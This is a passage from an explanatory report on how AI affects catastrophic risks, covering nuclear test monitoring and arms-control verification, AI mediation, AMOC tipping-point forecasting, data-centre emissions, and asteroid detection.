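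For now, AI probably raises the risk of nuclear war slightly. Better filtering could prevent some accidents, but only once it works, whereas fear of a rival's AI weapon can change military plans before the rival has built it. If that fear leads countries to build more warheads, any war would also be deadlier, so AI could increase the danger to human survival even if mutual deterrence holds.

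## Can AI help verify arms control and calm nuclear crises?

A state that limits its own weapons wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same. The usual standard, which the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave in the 1980s, is that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Verification can therefore miss minor violations. It must also protect secrets, because no state will let its rivals learn how its warheads work.

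New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, met both requirements. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and each told the other how many its missiles carried. Inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The hosts could keep the warheads covered during the count, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Suppose a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. The chance of finding nothing would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 percent, in the first year, and only 4 percent after three years. If one missile in 400 carried an extra warhead, inspectors would probably miss it for two decades, but such a small violation would hardly matter.

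### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but most of its verification had already ended. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty* puts the number of notifications at about 2,000 a year. Inspections stopped early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The expiry also removed the limits on both arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as it could, though it calls a build-up on that scale highly unlikely.

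No treaty has replaced New START. Russia had offered to respect its limits for another year without verification, and President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable.

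Even without inspections or Russian data, American officials concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, although it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly in 2024. Intelligence agencies can therefore already detect large violations from a distance. AI could help them detect smaller violations, or large ones sooner.

### How the test-ban network detects an explosion

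AI researchers have worked on nuclear test monitoring for well over a decade. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it, but its organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network. The table gives the number of stations in the full design.

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
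|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

Seismic stations are the main means of finding underground nuclear tests, but their data cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, and because the gas hardly reacts with anything, it may seep to the surface through cracks in the rock.

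At each seismic station, a computer compares the average strength of the shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a threshold, the computer records the arrival of a wave. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that this method is robust but ignores the shape of the signal. Neural networks can use the shape. PhaseNet, which Zhu and Beroza published in 2018, learned to mark arrivals by training on hundreds of thousands of earthquake recordings that analysts had marked by hand.

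Software then tries to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. It looks for a place and time that would explain them all, and usually requires arrivals at three or more stations. Analysts correct the software's list of events and add those it missed. According to Kitov, only about 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin start from the software's list.

Analysts also have to separate explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas most earthquakes come from blocks of rock sliding past each other, so they produce different mixtures of waves. Depth also helps, since nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down. The organisation gives its analysis to member states, which decide for themselves whether someone has tested a nuclear weapon.

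### NET-VISA

NET-VISA is a program that uses Bayesian statistics to match arrivals with events. It looks for the list of events that is most probable given everything the stations recorded:

*P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how plausible the list was before anyone looked at the recordings. It depends on where and how often earlier events happened, with some allowance for explosions in places that have never had one. The second term is how well the list explains the recordings, given that stations sometimes miss real waves or mistake noise for a wave. The program adds, removes and moves events on its list, keeping the changes that make the list more probable.

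This method can use the absence of a signal as evidence. Suppose three stations seem to have detected an explosion, but a fourth, which detects 90 percent of such explosions, recorded nothing. That result is about ten times less likely if the explosion happened than if it did not, so it cuts the odds of an explosion by a factor of about ten. A rule that only required three matching stations would not take the fourth station into account.

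*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer events than Global Association, the network's older program. NET-VISA had by then been proposed as the main system, but according to Kitov (2026), Global Association still produces the list analysts start from. Moore and Russell also built an experimental successor, SIGVISA, which analyses the full recordings instead of a list of arrivals. On data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier methods and cut the average location error by three quarters.

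### How small a test could a state hide?

The network located all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. According to a seismologist interviewed in Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here’s how we’d know*, monitors can detect and identify an underground explosion of about one kiloton, a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. At well-studied test sites, they can detect much smaller ones.

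Telling explosions from earthquakes has also become more reliable. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* describes a statistical method that was right 99 percent of the time on a set of known American tests, up from 82 percent. But even a 1 percent error rate matters when earthquakes are common. Kitov counts more than 5,000 seismic events between 2003 and 2025 in a region that includes Lop Nor, China's test site. That is over 200 a year, so if the method misclassified 1 percent of them, it would produce about two false alarms a year in that region alone.

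An earthquake can also hide an explosion. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada and added them to recordings of earthquakes. Their detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time against ordinary background noise, but only 37 percent of the time during an earthquake. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025), the earthquake had to be within about 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of the explosion to mask it. The finding overturns a 2012 conclusion that earthquakes could not mask explosions. But 1.7 tons is almost 600 times smaller than a kiloton, and a cheating state would have to wait for a suitable earthquake with its device ready to fire.

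A more practical way to cheat is to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves that reach the surrounding rock. Kitov thinks a cavity about 20 metres in radius might hide a one-kiloton explosion from seismic stations, though radioactive gas could still leak out.

The United States has accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The test-ban organisation said it had found no event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. Kitov searched three days of data again by comparing the signals with those of earlier events nearby. This method can detect explosions about ten times smaller than the standard method can. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, but their times and locations suggested that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, so his search neither confirms the accusation nor rules it out.

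### Counting weapons from space

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an American-Russian agreement that would keep New START's limits but verify them with satellites instead of on-site inspections. Each side would make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to see, an approach the paper calls "cooperative technical means". The Federation of American Scientists, where Korda works, published the proposal.

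Missile silos are hard to hide during construction. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that independent researchers found 320 new silos in China in 2021. To learn whether a silo contains a missile, the inspecting state would ask its rival to open the door as a satellite passed over. The rival could also uncover the top of a missile so that the inspecting state could count the warheads in the satellite images. Some of the warheads might be decoys, but the count would still give an upper limit on the number of real ones.

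Under Morić and Korda's proposal, AI would do much of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, and an algorithm can detect, classify and count the aircraft in them. They illustrate this with Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. The algorithm would then direct a higher-resolution camera to read a code painted on each bomber. AI could also compare radar images from different days to find tracks left by trucks at a warhead storage site. Compacted sand or metal chains across the access roads would make these tracks easier to detect.

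Satellites reveal less about uranium enrichment. They can photograph a new building or tunnel, but the image does not show whether centrifuges inside are making reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors still need to take samples. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) add that remote monitoring would have to find undeclared uranium mines, production plants and storage sites without knowing their locations in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, already uses series of radar images to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites between observations.

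Better monitoring could also help an attacker, since a system that can count every mobile missile might help destroy them. Morić and Korda propose letting crews remove the markings from their launchers before going on patrol, so that satellites could count them at base without identifying them elsewhere. That reduces the danger, but analysts could still use the clear images from the bases to train software that searches for launchers in the field.

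### Why governments may reject AI evidence

Developers have few real violations on which to train or test these systems. North Korea's six tests are the only declared nuclear tests this century. Experiments can supply some of the missing data. On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, 2026). The experiment imitated the kind of concealed explosion that China is accused of conducting (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). But a detector that works on explosions in American rock may be less accurate when therock is Chinese.

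A cheating state will also try to fool the software. It could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo, or cover a loaded one to make it look empty. Forged images are another danger. In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used AI to make false satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with features borrowed from Seattle and Beijing. Someone could use a forgery to accuse an innocent state, and a guilty state could dismiss a genuine image as fake. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered an image since it left the satellite operator, and images of the same site from several companies make a forgery harder to pass off as real.

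Even a correct AI finding may persuade nobody if its reasons are hidden. If a neural network reports a 96 percent chance that a rival has moved warheads, the accused government cannot check how it reached that figure and has a strong incentive to deny the claim. AI is more useful for selecting which of thousands of images or signals analysts should examine, because they can then present the image or recording itself as evidence. NET-VISA is easier to defend than most neural networks because experts can inspect and correct the probabilities it assigns to each station.

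### Translation, negotiation and mediation

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. It carries written messages, each in the sender's own language. AI could translate them almost instantly, and public bodies such as the European Commission already use machine translation for ordinary documents. But in a nuclear crisis, a threat might depend on whether a verb means "will" or "may", so a human translator should still check the text.

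AI can also help negotiators search the records of earlier talks, compare drafts and guess which terms the other side might accept. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, have experimented with such tools. The tools' advice would depend on the model used. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often recommended less aggressive actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. All seven are now obsolete, but a government could run the same kind of test before adopting a newer model.

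The best-known experiment in AI mediation is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support and revised it after members criticised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

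That is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional diplomats. The volunteers also had little reason to lie about what they wanted, whereas governments in a nuclear crisis often hide what they would accept because revealing it would weaken their position. Governments might also fear that the AI mediator's developer favoured the other side or could read their answers. An AI mediator would probably be more useful in the months before a crisis, when officials from rival states could use it to draft rules for hotlines or missile tests.

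### Keeping a line open

AI can also make crisis communication less trustworthy. A Russian prankster once convinced Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, that he was speaking to the UN secretary-general. AI that copies voices and faces makes such tricks easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise in Geneva in which four fictional nuclear states had to manage a crisis as their communications failed. Participants needed to tell deliberate deception from technical faults to choose a response, but they increasingly struggled to do so.

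The institute's proposed remedy is CATALINK, a backup messaging system for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states that would supplement existing hotlines. Each leader would have a simple, secure device called the Puck. The Broker would connect it to an always-on mesh network that can reroute messages if some links fail. Cryptographic authentication could show that a message came from the right device, even if an impostor convincingly imitated a leader's voice. The design doesn't depend on AI, and as of March 2026 the institute still described the system as a blueprint.

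A secure message is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that hotlines depend on trust and on people who already have the authority to reply. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could begin with such arrangements. The European Leadership Network points out that nuclear states could evaluate CATALINK without changing their policies or arsenals.

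## Does AI lower or raise the risk of extreme climate change?

Climate change gives people decades of warning, unlike a nuclear crisis, but its worst outcomes may depend on thresholds that scientists can't yet locate. AI could help find those thresholds and cut emissions, though its data centres produce emissions too, and any economic growth it causes could add more.

### How warming could lead to catastrophe

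Heat alone is very unlikely to kill everyone. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes more plausible routes to catastrophe. Warming could provoke wars, help diseases spread, or make food supplies and financial systems fail together. It could also leave people less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C to 86 percent at 4°C. Ord likewise thought that the existential risk from climate change straining the world might be as much as ten times the direct risk.

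The most likely amount of warming is a poor guide to this danger. Kemp and colleagues reported in 2022 that the world was heading for 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100, but the climate may respond more strongly than expected. They gave an 18 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5°C of warming. That looks high, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives at most a 34 percent chance that warming would fall anywhere outside its likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. But even a smaller chance could account for most of the total risk. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of moderate warming, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance of extreme warming, which has a 1 in 100 chance. Extreme warming would then account for about 92 percent of the risk.

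### The Atlantic circulation as a tipping point

Climate change could turn out much worse than the central forecast if it crosses a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state by its own dynamics. The most studied such system is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), in which warm, salty surface water flows north, releases its heat, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The heat keeps western Europe mild.

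Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the northern Atlantic less salty and less dense, so less of it sinks. This weakens the current, which then brings less salt north and weakens the sinking further. Past some threshold, this feedback might collapse the circulation even if warming stopped. Cooling the planet back to the threshold might not restart it, because a system that has tipped can stay in its new state until conditions reverse well past the point where it tipped.

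*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 workshop at which 61 specialists broadly agreed that warming will weaken the AMOC, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened and whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. A collapse would not by itself threaten human survival, but it could disrupt harvests across several continents at once.

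### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which scientists call critical slowing down. Imagine a ball in a bowl that is gradually becoming flatter. Each time someone nudges the ball, it takes longer to roll back to the middle and wanders farther from it. For a system that recovers at rate *k* while random disturbances keep pushing it,

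*autocorrelation = e^(−k × interval)*

*variance = s² / (2k)*

Autocorrelation measures how closely each observation resembles the previous one, variance measures how widely the observations spread, and *s* is the strength of the disturbances. If the recovery rate *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a year and *s* stays the same, a disturbance takes about 7 years to fade by half instead of 1.4. The autocorrelation between yearly observations rises from 0.61 to 0.90, and the variance grows fivefold.

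This method is attractive because it needs no detailed model of the ocean. But it requires the system to approach its threshold slowly and steadily, the disturbances to be small and simple, and the data to be plentiful. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets out these assumptions. Researchers often leave them unstated and have no clear way to check them.

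Direct measurements of the AMOC cover only about 20 years. With 20 yearly observations, an autocorrelation of 0.61 has a margin of error of about 0.35, so scientists could not reliably distinguish it from 0.90. Researchers build longer records, such as those of sea-surface temperature, by combining measurements from different instruments and filling in gaps. Both steps can change the record's variance and autocorrelation even if the ocean has stayed the same.

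### The dispute over 2057

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated a date. They predicted "with high confidence" that the AMOC would tip as soon as 2057. Their method assumes a fold, the standard kind of abrupt tipping point, in which a stable state disappears. Close to a fold,

*k = 2√m*

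where *m* is the remaining distance to the threshold in suitable units. If the climate moves towards the threshold at a constant speed, *k²* falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives the date.

Small errors in *k* can move the estimated date by decades. For example, if *k* was 0.5 in 1950 and 0.3 in 2000, a straight line through the two values of *k²* reaches zero in 2028. If *k* was actually 0.35 in 2000, the date becomes 2048. The AMOC might also be approaching a different kind of tipping point, called a Hopf bifurcation. In that case *k* itself, rather than *k²*, would fall in a straight line, and the original two values would give 2075.

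Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, objects that fitting one assumed model hides the uncertainty about whether that model is right, since the fold formula holds only near the threshold. He also doubts that researchers should look for warnings in whatever record best tracks the strength of the current, because in several simulations the strength itself shows no warning before a collapse. In 2023, Niklas Boers, who had reported warning signs in Atlantic records two years earlier, co-wrote a reply to such forecasts, arguing that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times.

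*Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the circulation could collapse between 2040 and 2065. This points the same way as the Ditlevsens' forecast but supports it only weakly, because the method learned from simulated data and the same kind of sparse observations.

van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, simulated a collapse in a leading climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from observations that it is heading for a tipping point. This signal has a physical explanation, which is an advantage. But fresh water drove their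 simulated collapse, and MacGilchrist and colleagues report that warmer air, which stops the ocean from releasing heat, is perhaps a more likely trigger in the real world.

The workshop participants broadly agreed that statistical warning signals are not yet fit for real-world use. The 2057 estimate therefore deserves little weight, but that does not mean the AMOC is safe.

### Teaching a network to recognise tipping

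Autocorrelation and variance can warn of a change without showing whether it will be abrupt or smooth. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, might extract more from the same records. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) noticed that even very complicated systems behave like one of a few simple equations near a tipping point. This let them train a network on simulations instead of thousands of real collapses.

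The researchers generated random mathematical models and ran each towards a fold, one of two other kinds of transition, or no transition. The network received only the part of each run before any transition and predicted which of the four outcomes would follow. On simulations held out from training, it scored 88.2 percent with 1,500 data points and 84.2 percent with 500. The score combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of real transitions it detected.

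Bury and colleagues then tried the network on six systems it had not been trained on, including a predator-prey model and sound in a heated tube. It clearly beat autocorrelation and variance in six of eight comparisons. It only matched autocorrelation on records of ancient climates, the test closest to the present problem. The researchers had also chosen real data in which earlier studies had reported slowing down before a transition, so the test was easier than monitoring an ocean whose future is unknown.

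Later systems address particular weaknesses:

- Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network to predict when a system will tip, including from measurements taken at irregular intervals.
- Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, built a network that looks only for folds. A second check flags data unlike anything in its training, because earlier networks often mistook a smooth transition for an abrupt one.
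- *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) introduces TipPFN, which adapts to a new system from the data it receives, without retraining. It detected transitions earlier and more accurately than older methods across 14 systems from climate, engineering and biology.

Grohganz and colleagues applied their network to records of ancient events such as the growth of the Antarctic ice sheet. Its results generally agreed with those of older methods, but some depended on which version of the network or which stretch of data was used. All these records end in a known transition, so they provide little evidence of how often the network would raise a false alarm.

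### Why the warnings can still fail

As in nuclear warning, most alarms can be false when the real event is unlikely. Suppose the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) has a 5 percent chance of tipping in the next 50 years, and a neural network warns of 90 percent of real collapses but also raises an alarm in 20 percent of cases where no collapse is coming. Only about 19 percent of its alarms would be right. Du Plessis and colleagues report that deep-learning systems remain prone to false alarms on data unlike their training data, and sometimes put the probability of tipping at 100 percent long before it happens. Such certainty makes little sense while people can still change future emissions.

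Some transitions give no such warning. A large random disturbance, such as a run of unusual winters, could push a system past its tipping point while it was still recovering quickly from small ones. In those cases, forecasters can only estimate a probability. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a calculation, based on a highly simplified ocean model, that gave a 15 percent chance of a partial AMOC collapse in the next 100 years.

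A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. Researchers at Utrecht University ran a climate model twice, raising carbon dioxide by 0.5 parts per million a year in one run and by 2.5, about today's rate, in the other. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026), the AMOC stayed stable at 5°C of slow warming but collapsed at about 2°C when warming was fast. These are only two runs of one model, and Lohmann notes that nearly identical simulations can end differently. If the result holds, there is no single safe temperature for a network to find, and slowing the rise in emissions would help even if the planet reached the same temperature.

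TipPFN's developers designed it partly for such cases, and Du Plessis and colleagues judge that this approach is reasonably good at predicting tipping caused by random disturbances or rapid change. Nobody can test these systems on a modern AMOC collapse, because none has occurred.

### Simulating climates nobody has seen

AI can also speed up climate simulation. A conventional model calculates step by step how air, water and heat move, and a long run can occupy a supercomputer for months. An AI emulator learns from earlier simulations or observations to predict the result directly. Because it is much faster, scientists can run it thousands of times and look for the rare outcomes that matter most for existential risk.

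Machine learning can also help researchers find more AMOC collapses in the original models with the same amount of computing. Researchers have trained an algorithm to estimate how close each simulation is to a collapse. The computer then copies the runs that come closest and abandons the others. This method keeps the physical equations, so it is easier to trust than a pure emulator.

AI emulators are better for exploring possible climate disasters than for ruling them out, because they are least reliable in climates unlike those they were trained on. An emulator that is accurate for the past century's weather may be badly wrong about a world 4°C warmer. No instrument has recorded an ocean with a collapsed AMOC, so emulators have to be trained on simulated collapses, and they then reproduce the simulations' mistakes. Lohmann warns that the observations available for training are very limited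 compared with the number of ways the climate could behave.

### What could people do with a warning?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to build a warning system that combines AI with physical models and better measurements. Its £114 million programme, described in *Forecasting Tipping Points*, focuses on the subpolar gyre, a system of North Atlantic currents closely connected to the AMOC. The programme will use underwater instruments and measure fresh water flowing from Greenland, which could ease the data shortage that limits every method above. ARIA plans a first demonstration in late 2027 (*From signals to decisions*, 2026) and wants a basic working system by 2030.

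ARIA accepts that reliable warning of a tipping point may be impossible, and it does not promise to predict an exact date. An ARIA-funded scientist who studies Greenland's glaciers told Euronews (2026) that there was a real chance nobody would be able to predict sudden ice losses.

Even a correct warning is useful only if people have time to act:

*time to spare = warning time − time to decide − time to carry out the decision*

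If a warning came 30 years ahead and governments took 10 years to agree and another 25 to cut emissions enough, they would be five years late. They might still prevent a collapse if the system responded slowly and they brought temperatures back down quickly after the threshold was crossed. Scientists call this a safe overshoot. But Lohmann shows that when conditions change quickly, the system's slowing down may become visible only long after the threshold has passed.

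Adaptation can take less time. Thirty years would be long enough to breed hardier crops, build food reserves and strengthen European heating systems. These measures would reduce deaths even if nobody could stop the AMOC from collapsing. Some of them, like many emission cuts, would be worthwhile even without a warning, so warnings are most valuable when they justify expensive steps.

Governments might also react badly to forecasts. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that countries cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies, so a vague forecast could weaken an agreement. An alarming forecast might lead a government to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Kemp and colleagues warn that if a war or other disaster then interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly, and the extreme outcome would be worse than the warming the spraying had masked.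 They suggest a treaty under which stronger commitments would take effect automatically when agreed warning signs appeared. Such a treaty would need much more reliable warning signs than those available now.

### AI's own emissions

The table gives the most recent figures for AI's effect on energy, from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and adds a judgement of how firm each one is. The first three rows cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

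| Quantity | Estimate | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours | Fairly firm, since it describes the recent past |
| Electricity used in 2030 | 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of world demand | Moderate, since shortages of chips and grid connections limit faster growth |
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2035 | About 350 million tonnes a year | Weaker, since it depends on how companies generate the power |
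| Energy that AI could save by 2035 | Over 13 exajoules, 3% of world consumption | Weak, since it assumes that industry overcomes the barriers to using AI |
| Extra energy demand in 2035 from AI-driven growth | 1–4% | Weak, since it depends on how much AI raises output |

The IEA's forecast for data centre emissions in 2035 has risen to 350 million tonnes, from the 300 million reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The new figure is still less than 1 percent of the 41.6 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2024. By the IPCC's central estimate, each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so emitting 350 million tonnes every year for a century would add less than 0.02°C.

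The IEA's latest summary does not convert the possible savings into tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the saved energy were as polluting as the world average, saving 3 percent would avoid roughly a billion tonnes a year, about three times the data centres' emissions. This comparison is tilted in AI's favour because it sets savings that are only possible against emissions that are on course to happen. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest obstacle to using more AI. Economic growth from AI might also raise energy use by 1 to 4 percent, which could cancel the savings.

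Some of technology companies' choices of power supply lower climate risk, and others raise it. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, these companies signed about 40 percent of that year's corporate contracts for renewable power, and they have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of planned small nuclear reactors. Many are also building gas plants beside their data centres because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be running by 2030.

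AI will probably change the risk of extreme warming very little before 2035, but transformative AI could change it much more. If data centres kept doubling their electricity use every five years after 2030, by 2055 they would use about as much as the whole world is likely to use in 2030. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, but generating that much electricity from fossil fuels would make AI a serious climate threat. The same AI might also make solar power, storage and carbon removal far cheaper. People would still have to build the equipment and retire the old power stations, so the outcome would depend on whether clean energy grew faster than AI's energy demand.

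## Can machine learning warn of asteroids, eruptions and solar storms?

People have no influence on how often volcanoes erupt or storms leave the Sun, so AI can't make these hazards more frequent. Its main use is to help people anticipate them. The table gives rough figures for events large enough to do worldwide damage. The rate for solar storms is especially uncertain because systematic magnetic measurements go back less than two centuries.

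| Hazard | Size | How often | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | More than 1 kilometre across | Once in 500,000 years | Decades, if astronomers have already found it |
| Volcano | More than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash | Once in 17,000 years | Hours to months for ordinary eruptions, unknown for the largest |
| Solar storm | At least as strong as the storm of 1859 | Once in one or two centuries | About 15 minutes to 4 days |

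### Linking points of light into orbits

In telescope images, an asteroid looks like a faint star that moves from one image to the next. To calculate its orbit, astronomers need its position on several nights, so they have to work out which points on different nights are the same object. If the same 100 asteroids appear on each of five nights, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, ways to choose one point from each night, and only 100 of them are right.

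The usual software starts with pairs of points from a single night, 20 to 90 minutes apart. Each pair gives an object's speed and direction, which the software uses to estimate where it will be on later nights. But the telescope has to photograph each patch of sky at least twice a night, which can halve the area it covers.

*THOR* (Moeyens, Jurić and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its program chooses a "test orbit" that an asteroid might follow and calculates where an object on it would appear in each image. It then collects the points near those positions and measures where they lie relative to the imaginary object. A real asteroid on the same orbit would stay in one place relative to that object, and one on a similar orbit would drift away in a nearly straight line. The program tries many drift speeds, each time subtracting the resulting drift from the points' positions. At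 the right speed, an asteroid's points cluster in one spot. The program then checks whether an orbit around the Sun fits the points in each cluster.

THOR recovered 97.4 percent of the known asteroids it could have found in two weeks of images from a Californian sky survey. The test covered objects that orbit, on average, more than 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth does, so most were in the main asteroid belt and could not hit Earth. THOR can also miss an asteroid whose orbit resembles none of its test orbits. It needs a lot of computing power, but *Linking Sky-plane Observations of Moving Objects* (2023) presents an alternative that would need about a thousandth of the computing time.

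These programs rely on the laws of motion instead of learning from examples. Astronomers know those laws so precisely that a neural network would add little to the orbit calculation itself.

### How many dangerous asteroids are left?

Astronomers had found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids before the newest software and telescopes arrived. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 that are more than a kilometre across and estimates that 50 have yet to be found, so the search was about 95 percent complete. None of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next century. For asteroids over 140 metres, which could devastate a region, the search was 45 percent complete, with 11,373 found and about 14,000 undiscovered.

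The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find many of the smaller asteroids. University of Washington (2026) researchers, who built its asteroid software, reported more than 11,000 new asteroids from about six weeks of early observations. Only 33 were near-Earth objects, and none threatens Earth. The researchers expect Rubin to find nearly 90,000 more near-Earth objects, while *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025) forecasts about 127,000. The increase is not yet visible in the overall count of known near-Earth asteroids, which ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) puts at 43,227, with slightly fewer discoveries in 2026 than in 2025.

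Statistical methods can help astronomers choose which of Rubin's discoveries to follow up before they fade. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) describes a score that estimates how likely a moving point is to be a near-Earth object. In a sample of 285,126 short tracks from known objects, the score predicted that 399 came from near-Earth objects, and 393 did. A search of the leftover tracks also found four objects that Rubin had photographed 11 to 16 days before anyone reported them.

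### How the odds of an impact change

Soon after the asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered in December 2024, astronomers calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, and their estimate of the chance of impact rose to 3.1 percent. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. Follow-up observations ruled out a collision in 2032.

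As astronomers measure an asteroid's path more precisely, the estimated chance that it will hit Earth often rises before it falls, even though the path itself stays the same. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that Earth takes up 13,000 kilometres of it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 percent. Better observations might shorten the line to 325,000 kilometres with Earth still on it, which would raise the chance to 4 percent. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

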